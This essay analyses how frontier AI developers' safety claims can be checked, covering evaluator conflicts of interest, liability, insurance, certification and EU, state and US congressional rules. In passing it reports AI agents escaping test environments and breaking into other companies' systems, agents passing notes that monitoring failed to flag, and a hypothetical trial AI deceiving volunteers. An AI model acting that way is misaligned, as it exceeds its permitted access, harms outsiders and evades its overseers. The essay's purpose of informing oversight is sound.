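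METR has published two conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, one on the weakness of Anthropic's staff survey and one on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably have published neither. However, METR agreed both times that the risk of catastrophe was low, so its record doesn't yet show how it or Anthropic would act if a finding could stop a profitable release.

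Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has a more conventional conflict of interest. In December 2025 the two formed a business group to help other companies adopt Claude, so Accenture can earn more when customers trust Anthropic's models. Andersen's consulting work for Enron put it in a similar position.

### The evaluators' own standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. The Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) covers evaluators who work inside a developer. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

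The signatories want developers to use evaluators they don't own or govern and do no other significant business with. No payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep editorial control and be able to speak directly to the developer's board, and the developer should limit its nondisclosure agreements. Redactions should protect only critical interests, such as security and privacy, and the process should have a time limit. Evaluators should have funding that continues after an unflattering report.

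Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, thinks the AEF-1 standard is full of loopholes. Its checklist asks whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who recently left or consulted for one of these companies, or are negotiating a job with one. The METR evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job could truthfully answer "no". Scientific journals commonly also ask about the previous few years (48 months at *PNAS*).

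AEF-1 also bars the developer under review from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's outside assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's stake would tend to make an evaluator too harsh rather than too lenient.

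In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects more broadly that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust METR's assessment materially less if METR published every detail of a conflict. If the companies sold oil or tobacco, many people would probably say that the outsider would trust it less.

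None of these examples shows that an evaluator changed a finding. Bak-Coleman learned of the METR job talks from METR's disclosure, and AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, though its specific questions are too narrow. Asking about recent and prospective jobs too would easily close the gap in the employment question.

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing to AEF-1, and Bak-Coleman argued in the second that this didn't settle the matter. The Forum is also not neutral, because evaluators helped write the standard for their own independence. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and METR's staff contributed to the standard.

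### Whether developers act on the findings

Even a fully independent evaluator can achieve nothing if the developer ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 per cent), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding.

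Developers didn't necessarily ignore all 154. They may have fixed some problems without announcing it, or already known about them. If they quietly dealt with half of those cases, they would have acted on about 57 per cent of the significant findings. But outsiders can't credit developers for fixes that weren't made public. The Belfer Center study also doesn't compare outside findings with the developers' own, so it can't show that companies take outsiders less seriously than their employees.

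The researchers found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those through binding action. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors' reports went to a regulator that could penalise a plant.

### The case for evaluators inside the company

Despite these problems, there is a good argument for giving outsiders deep access. METR, for example, could question Anthropic's public account of its research speed because it had seen the private version. An evaluator who is present before a release can also raise a problem while it is still easy to fix.

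Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave after an unwelcome report. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and only the authority Anthropic allows it. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

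Working inside the company could strengthen those ties. An embedded evaluator eats lunch with the people whose work they criticise and depends on them for explanations. The gradual pressure that Moore and colleagues call moral seduction seems more likely there than in a separate office. The US nuclear regulator also stations inspectors at power plants, but it employs them and limits how long they stay at one site. AI evaluation organisations could at least rotate the staff they embed.

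Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that developers rarely make standard, structured claims about safety that an outsider can cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Bias is hard to detect when an evaluator has to rely on private evidence and its own judgement. It was easier to detect in Gujarat, where auditors measured smoke and a second person with the same instrument could show that they were wrong.

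### Separating the evaluator from the client

Several proposals would bring AI evaluation closer to the Gujarat experiment. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body modelled on the accounting oversight board to supervise the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single organisation to accredit and fund evaluators.

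Developers could also pay into a common fund, as Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* recommends. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, would help to start it. No evaluator would then lose its income by displeasing one company. But if the developers together decided who received the money, evaluators would still have a reason not to upset the industry, just as the FDA does when its fees come up for renewal. The fund would need managers whom the developers couldn't appoint or remove.

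A fund also wouldn't help much if developers could still choose the evaluator. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises plans for licensed private verifiers, including those in the proposed FRONTIER Act, because developers would typically select and pay the verifiers. Random assignment would take the choice away from developers, but it requires enough competent evaluators to choose from. If only three organisations can assess a new model and two have staff who recently worked for its developer, only one is an acceptable choice.

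Repeating part of the assessment may be easier to arrange than repeating all of it, and would cost far less. A developer could give a second evaluator access to a random sample of the first one's tests and records, without telling the first which ones. This would give the first evaluator a reason to be careful, even if the developer had chosen it. The second evaluator should come from a different background, such as a government institute, because two organisations that share funders and former colleagues might make the same mistake.

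## Whether liability and insurance can make a developer's word credible

An outside evaluator that wrongly approves an agent may lose clients, but it doesn't normally pay for the damage the agent does. If a developer had to pay for that damage, it would have a reason to certify honestly even when nobody could check its work. The developer might then buy insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it insures an unsafe agent, so it has a reason to check whether the agent is safe.

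Suppose a developer would earn an extra $10 million by letting an agent work without approvals, and an untrustworthy agent would cause $50 million of harm. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, the release is profitable only if the agent has less than a 20 per cent chance of being untrustworthy, so outsiders can learn something from the release. If the developer expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, perhaps because victims can't prove their case, the release is profitable at any chance below 80 per cent, and outsiders learn much less.

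Even if a developer must pay for all the harm its system causes, outsiders learn from its assurances only what the developer believes. In experiments on lawsuits, people guessed in their own favour even when they were rewarded for accuracy. A developer could likewise risk money on too favourable a view of its own system.

### What a victim has to prove

In the United States, injured people usually seek compensation by suing for negligence. Law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that proper care would have prevented the injury. Courts interpret reasonable care narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that ran the usual tests would therefore probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that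 the safeguards might fail.

Courts can demand more than the usual practice, however. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. A court could similarly decide that the AI industry's usual tests are too weak. But the victim would have to show which better test the developer should have run, and the developer holds most of the evidence for that.

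Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the activity caused the harm. US law applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants courts to apply it to the most advanced AI systems. Then a developer could no longer defend itself by showing that it had followed standard practice, so it would have a reason to invent better tests.

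Strict liability has costs too. In a paper whose abstract LexBlog published, Mark Geistfeld points out that many victims already have health or other insurance. If developers also had to insure against the same injuries, they would pass on the cost in higher prices, and the public could pay twice for the same protection. That is a good reason not to apply strict liability to every small AI error, but it has less force when an AI ruins a stranger's server, because the stranger may have no insurance against damage by AI.

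Customers often give up much of their right to compensation when they sign a contract. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research centre, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic and others offer similar terms, though they protect customers against some copyright claims. A business that pays $100,000 a year could therefore recover at most $100,000 if an agent destroyed records worth millions. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, courts long ago rejected such disclaimers for physical products but still allow them for software. A developer that recommends unsupervised use under these terms risks little money if its recommendation is wrong.

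These limits don't bind people who haven't signed a contract with the developer, but those people may struggle to get evidence. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and for $100 million of computing to strengthen defences across the AI community. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when CSIS wrote its paper.

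### When the harm exceeds what the developer owns

Even strict liability, like a lost reputation, can't cost a company more than it is worth. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in 1986. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay its victims everything a court awards them.

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $500 billion. A safeguard that costs $600 million would halve the chance, cutting the expected harm from $2 billion to $1 billion, so society should want the developer to buy it. But the developer can't lose more than $500 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $500 million to $250 million. It would be spending $600 million to save $250 million, so it declines.

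In general, the developer buys a safeguard if

*d* × min(*H*, *A*) > *c*

where *d* is the reduction in the chance of harm, *H* is the size of the harm, *A* is what the developer is worth and *c* is the cost of the safeguard. For the same system and safeguard:

| Developer's worth | Saving to the developer | Does it buy the $600 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 million | No |
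| $500 billion | $250 million | No |
| $1.2 trillion | $600 million | Either |
| $2 trillion or more | $1 billion | Yes |

A company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after it went public, would buy the safeguard, but a small rival with an equally dangerous system would not.

There is evidence that companies do behave this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found limited assets had a strong effect, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. But Trout was surprised to conclude that limited assets are probably not the main problem for the largest AI developers, at least for losses up to about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Anthropic alone had more than six times that amount in cash before it went public.

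Trout thinks that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort decisions more. If a developer worth $2 trillion wrongly believed that the chance of disaster was 0.001 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, it would value the safeguard at only $10 million. The threat of a lawsuit would not persuade it to adopt the safeguard, even though it could pay for all the harm.

### Punitive damages for near misses

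Weil proposes to address the asset limit by charging developers for disasters that almost happened. For example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer side effects and sue. The harm is small enough for the developer to pay for, but the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal. The court would therefore add punitive damages for the much larger disaster the developer risked by using such a system.

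Suppose there are 100 near misses for every $2 trillion disaster. If courts charged $20 billion for each near miss, the developer would face the full expected cost of the disaster. The developer in the example above would have a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, so its expected charge would be $2 billion. If the $600 million safeguard also halved the chance of near misses, it would cut that expected charge by $1 billion and be worth buying.

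With ten near misses per disaster, each charge would have to be $200 billion. With only one, it would have to be the full $2 trillion, and the developer's assets would again limit what it paid. Weil accepts that the proposal can't deal with the most extreme risks unless near misses are much more common than disasters. A system that behaved well until it could do great damage might cause no near misses first.

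The legal obstacles are also serious. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that courts have never used punitive damages this way, and that doing so might violate the US Constitution's Due Process Clause, which limits excessive awards. Judges and juries would also have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been. One expert might see the break-ins of 2026 as a warning of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, while another might see them as the result of a badly configured test. Because such large awards would depend on that estimate, developers might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safeguards.

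The proposal could also discourage honesty. Developers are often the first to learn of a near miss, and Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models. If each disclosure could have cost it $20 billion, its staff would have had strong reason to describe the incidents as harmless, or not to look for them. A separate penalty for concealment would help only if someone could discover the concealment.

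### How insurers check their clients

An insurer keeps the premiums of clients that cause no harm and loses money on those that do, so it gains by telling them apart. It can inspect clients, require safeguards, charge careful clients less, make clients pay part of each loss and refuse claims from those that break the terms. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and uses the results to set premiums.

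Insurance can make a developer more or less careful, depending on what the insurer can see. Suppose a policy covers $50 million of harm, and the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay all of it. A premium that just covers this expected loss is $500,000 a year. If the developer halves the risk and the insurer notices, the premium falls by $250,000, so a safeguard that costs $100,000 a year is worth buying.

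If the insurer sets premiums by revenue alone, buying the safeguard doesn't lower the developer's premium. Insurance then weakens the developer's reason to buy it, because the insurer would pay for the harm. Economists call this effect "moral hazard". An insurer that can't see how its clients behave may also attract the riskiest ones, since they gain most from a policy at an average price.

Insurers also need to avoid too many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay about 100 claims a year and very rarely more than 130. But if all the businesses use the same AI model and would all suffer the loss from the same defect, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion that year. The average cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but an insurer with $130 million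 set aside would usually survive in the first case and could be ruined in the second.

AI insurers have few past losses to base prices on, and those losses vary enormously. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Developers also replace their models so often that insurers may learn little about this year's agents from last year's claims. Insurers can test a model directly, which is much cheaper and safer than testing a nuclear reactor to destruction, but they need the developer to give them access.

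### The market in 2026

Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of the requests by April. A company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in 2025. Its exclusion for general liability policies took effect in January 2026, and by July it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

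An insurer with permission to exclude AI may still cover it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but had no plans to use it. CSIS reports that most existing business policies still seem to cover AI, often without mentioning it. A July report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies of this kind, which insurers had not priced for the risk.

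Insurance doesn't help an outsider judge a developer if the insurer excludes all AI risks or covers them by accident without pricing them. In both cases, the insurer treats careful and careless developers alike.

A few specialists do assess AI systems individually. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per client, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Munich Re and its client agree on a target for accuracy or errors, and Munich Re pays if the system falls short. This is close to a financially backed certificate, since Munich Re loses money if it has misjudged the system. But the target is for one system in one use, and a low error rate on mortgage applications, for example, is little evidence of whether an agent would break into a stranger's server.

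The largest developers can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover the claims they face. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* report from October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered using a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can organise a developer's savings, but it adds no independent judgement, because the developer is still paying for its own mistakes.

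### The nuclear precedent

The US government faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when private insurers were unwilling to carry the full risk of a nuclear accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped plant owners' liability for an accident. Owners had to carry the private insurance then available, and the federal government promised to cover further claims up to the cap. The industry later took over most of the government's share.

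| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | About $15 billion, at up to $158 million per reactor |
| Beyond these | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total insurance pool for nuclear accidents at more than $16 billion. Reactor owners pay into the second layer of the pool only after an accident too costly for the first. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) says owners would pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting all the second layer's money would take more than six years. No accident has ever used the second layer, not even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

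Every owner would have to pay for one owner's accident, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. Insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that in the 1970s insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated once in every 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate means one incident every four years, and the government's means one every 200. The insurers' estimate proved roughly right, according to Trout.

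The limit on liability is the weakest part of the precedent. It helps owners get insurance and investment, but as Kierans and colleagues point out, it doesn't limit the damage a disaster can do. If the law capped an AI developer's liability at $16 billion, the $600 million safeguard in the earlier example would save the developer only $8 million, compared with $250 million without the cap. Weil rejects a cap for AI, arguing that a cap suits a law meant to compensate victims but not one meant to prevent disasters.

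A federal regulator licenses and inspects nuclear plants, so their safety doesn't depend on insurance alone. There are also few of them, and everyone knows where they are. CSIS points out that a defect in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses, which would make it hard to decide what counted as one accident and who should pay. This is less of a problem if only the few companies that build the most advanced models have to buy insurance.

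### Whether compulsory insurance would reduce harm

Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and barring them from using their own captive insurers to provide it. Commercial insurers probably wouldn't offer that much, so Trout suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. If they refused, the government could make the insurance industry set up a joint pool. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover, but says the company did not fund this research.

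The insurance looks affordable. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about what Anthropic earned in a little over a day last summer. If good safeguards halved that premium, a developer would save $100 million a year. The saving could pay for a lot of testing but might not persuade the company to delay a model that earned billions.

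A mutual could draw on its members' engineers and share safety research and information about incidents that companies would otherwise keep secret. Each member would lose money if it let a rival take careless risks. But all the members would be AI developers, with a common interest in low premiums and undemanding standards. Trout argues that a mutual is independent enough because no single client controls its board, though this protects it less from the members' shared interests than from any one member.

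The essay in AI Frontiers that criticises developers for choosing their own verifiers also recommends compulsory insurance. A developer would still look for the cheapest insurer, just as it might look for the most lenient verifier. But unlike a lenient verifier, an insurer that charged too little to cover a dangerous agent would eventually have to pay the claims. Claims for a rare disaster could be decades away, though, and a manager at the insurer could collect many years of premiums and bonuses first.

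Sceptics doubt that insurers would do much checking. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, base their case on cyber insurance, which the US government once hoped would make companies improve their security. Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires, which could show that a client used encryption but not that it did so properly. Most set prices by the client's revenue and industry, so better security rarely earned a discount. A sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise.

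Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes keep an investigation's findings from being recorded or shared because a victim could use them in court. An AI insurer might similarly advise a developer to write less down, which would make the developer's safety claims harder to check. Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer regulators to require audits, tests and incident reports.

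Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and require protections such as multi-factor authentication, where logging in takes more than a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits them with making this protection common. Trout adds that cyber insurers' claims stayed well below their premiums in 2017, even though two large attacks that year caused about $3 billion in insured losses.

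The 2017 figures show that insurers could set premiums high enough overall, which Schwarcz and Wolff don't deny, but not that an insurer could tell a careful client from a careless one. Premiums set without that distinction still have some value, because a premium that rises with sales makes a developer pay something for spreading a risky product widely. However, if two developers of the same size pay the same premium, it can't help a customer decide which one to trust.

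The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Trout reports that even sceptics accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses, and both sides want developers to disclose incidents. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a group advising California on AI policy that insurance depends on the underlying law. If a developer doesn't expect to pay for harm, it has little reason to buy cover, and its insurer has little reason to prevent the harm. If courts find developers liable only for falling short of standard practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry might benefit from keeping that standard low. Trout therefore favours strict liability for catastrophes, and a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for some harm that their models do to outsiders.

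### Certificates that protect developers from lawsuits

Some proposals would protect developers from certain lawsuits if they obtain a certificate. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the government license several competing private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could volunteer for a yearly audit by one of them. If it met the standards, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue it. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the government could withdraw the licence of a body that ignored violations.

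Ball compares AI with the telephone network. People who lose money to a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI will have so many uses that its developers can't sensibly be held responsible for every misuse. Without a law on developers' liability, judges and juries with no special expertise would set the first standards from whichever cases reached them. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims. Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded reaches them, compared with 85 per cent under the US government's scheme for vaccine injuries.

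The weakness is that a certified developer would have less of its own money at stake. If it expected misuse claims of $100 million a year, it would pay almost that much for protection, so it would have a strong reason to choose whichever private body was easiest to satisfy. These bodies would depend on developers for business, as hired evaluators do now, and being refused a certificate would cost a developer far more than an unflattering report does. Licensing could restrain the bodies, but only if the government could tell when one was being lenient.

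Victims may lose little from the protection if they rarely win such cases anyway, and in return an outsider would audit the developer every year. Ball also accepts that a developer could be liable if its model escaped during testing and defrauded people, so an agent that deleted the wrong files by itself would seem to fall outside the protection too. The proposal would do more to weaken a developer's claim that criminals can't misuse its model than its claim that an agent can work unsupervised.

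California's legislature considered a version of this bargain, SB 813, under which the state attorney general would have accredited the private bodies. Fathom, the nonprofit that backed the bill, had Ball as a fellow. According to AI Frontiers, the bill failed this session. In the spring of 2026, Connecticut passed a more cautious law creating a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a developer in court without protecting it completely. That seems a better design, because a victim could still try to show that the developer hadn't deserved its certificate.

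### Which claims money can back

Liability works best for claims about frequent failures that victims can recognise and trace. Suppose a developer promises to pay $10,000 whenever its agent deletes a customer's database without permission, and charges an extra $1 per task for the promise. It makes money only if such deletions happen less than once in 10,000 tasks. A customer can therefore infer that the developer expects a lower rate, without trusting its tests. If the developer is wrong, it will soon find out from the payouts.

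A developer's promise to pay for damage its agent causes is credible only to the extent that the customer can prove what happened. The developer would need to hand over the agent's records after a failure, or let an outsider keep them, and it couldn't cap its payments at a year's fees. Someone who has no contract with the developer, such as the owner of a server the agent damaged, would need the same records and a law that made the developer pay without proof of carelessness.

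Liability and insurance do much less to support a claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe. The developer can't pay for most of the harm, no insurer sells enough cover, and decades without an insurance claim may prove little. Liability also does little about damage that is spread thinly across many people or has many causes. Weil's example is election interference by AI systems, for which nobody would be entitled to sue.

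Outsiders would learn almost nothing from a developer's promise to pay $2 trillion if its system caused a disaster. A developer worth $500 billion would lose $500 billion whether it had promised $1 trillion or $2 trillion, so the larger promise would cost it nothing extra.

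## Which parts of the decision the law leaves to developers

If a developer can't back its claims with enough money, the law can take part of the decision away from it. Certifying a product involves five tasks: setting the pass mark, producing the evidence, judging whether the evidence meets it, deciding whether the product can go on the market, and checking afterwards how it performs. The table shows who does each task, using US practice for aircraft, drugs and cars. "Frontier AI" means the most advanced general-purpose models.

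| Task | Aircraft | Bank capital (with banks' own models) | Drugs | Cars | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the pass mark | FAA | Regulators | FDA | NHTSA | Developer |
| Produce evidence | Manufacturer | Bank | Drug company | Car maker | Developer, with some outside tests |
| Judge it | Mostly the manufacturer's employees, for the FAA | Bank, using models that regulators approve | FDA | Car maker | Developer, sometimes with outside review |
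| Decide | FAA | Regulators approve the model, then the bank calculates its own requirement | FDA | Car maker | Developer, in most cases |
| Check afterwards | FAA and accident investigators | Bank and regulators | FDA and drug company | NHTSA, which can order recalls | Mostly the developer, plus the European Commission in the EU |

### The most dangerous tasks to leave with the maker

Every maker in the table produces most of the evidence about its own product. This can distort the results, as sponsored drug trials show, but the maker knows the product best, and having someone else produce the evidence would be expensive. The distortion is smaller when an outsider sets the main outcome measure before testing begins and has a list of all the tests.

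Unlike other companies that certify themselves, AI developers also set their own pass mark. US car makers, for example, certify their own vehicles against standards that the government writes. A lenient pass mark can easily do more damage than a biased test. Suppose ten agents do something harmful in 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1 per cent of their tasks, and only those at 0.3 per cent or below are safe enough to work without approvals. A developer that measures these rates perfectly but sets the pass mark at 0.8 per cent will certify eight agents, five of them too dangerous. If an outsider sets the pass mark at 0.3 per cent and the developer understates every rate by a quarter, roughly the bias found among German banks, it will certify four agents, one of them too dangerous. The developer would have to understate the rates by more than 60 per cent to certify all five dangerous agents that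 the lenient pass mark lets through.

Publishing a pass mark lets outsiders object to it. But they need some idea of what level would be sensible, and the developer has most of the information needed to work that out.

Checking afterwards exposes mistakes in the other four tasks, as records of loan defaults exposed the German banks' bias. If only the developer knows what its agents did, a badly chosen pass mark can stay in use for years.

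The final decision to release matters less when failures are small and the maker can recall the product, but a recall can't undo a catastrophe. So for ordinary agent failures, the most dangerous tasks to leave with a developer seem to be setting the pass mark and doing the later checks. For catastrophic risks, they seem to include the decision to release as well. The comparison can't prove this because these industries differ in too many ways.

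### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act classes some systems as "high-risk" because of how they are used, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act sets requirements for these systems, but for most of the uses it lists, the provider checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, with no outside body involved. This resembles the US system for cars, except that the requirements are vaguer. The Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the provider also largely decides what level is sufficient, unless technical standards specify it. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses until as late as December 2027.

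Separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model, and the accompanying voluntary code of practice lets each developer define which risks are acceptable.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. An outsider can therefore check a model after release and, in a serious enough case, overrule the developer's decision to sell it.

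On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can examine models on the market but may have little power over the testing before release, when these break-ins happened.

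### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. When both were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that the frameworks would have to cover risk assessment, safeguards and security. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published frameworks as the core of an emerging consensus on how to regulate the most advanced models.

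Under these laws the developer still chooses the pass mark, but it has to write it down. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. Anthropic was earning about that much every eight minutes last summer. The threat of a fine makes the developer's promises more credible, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less.

The incident reports let outsiders do a little of the later checking. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws cover cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, while an early federal draft left these cases out. But the developer usually has to notice the deception first, and for months OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag its agents' notes to one another.

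### Three bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The proposals differ in which tasks they would take from developers.

| Task | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
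|---|---|---|---|
| Set the pass mark | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator, in effect, when it grants or refuses approval | Government |
| Produce and judge evidence | Developer, then independent verifiers | Developer, then independent verifiers | Developer, then government evaluators inside the company |
| Decide | Developer, unless the government blocks the model | Regulator, which must approve each release | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks the model |

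Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its requirements include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, noted that this version would have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing and incident reporting for the most advanced models. Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

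Of the three proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest in taking the final decision away from developers. The SAFE AI Act would take away the most tasks, and its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. That act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors of all three will almost certainly have to start again in the next.

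After last summer's break-ins, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argued for the FRONTIER Act's approach in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). They pointed out that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. They want the government to license private verifiers to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They expect this to create a market for engineers and auditors outside the developers, and to produce assessments that insurers could use.

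Fathom's leaders make a strong point about disclosure. Hugging Face noticed one intrusion itself, but Anthropic found its models' break-ins only when it went back through old records. The comparison with aviation supports the Fathom leaders' argument less well. They correctly note that Boeing wouldn't decide alone whether a plane was ready to fly, but the FAA had the final say on the 737 MAX and approved it. Fathom has also promoted licensed verifiers for years, so its leaders have an interest of their own. If developers choose and pay the verifiers, those verifiers will have the same main weakness as hired evaluators.

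Hadfield praised an earlier version of the federal bill because the government would set the acceptable level of risk. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), she wrote that state transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Without a binding federal standard, a verifier working under the revised FRONTIER Act might have to judge a company largely against a risk level that the company had helped to choose.

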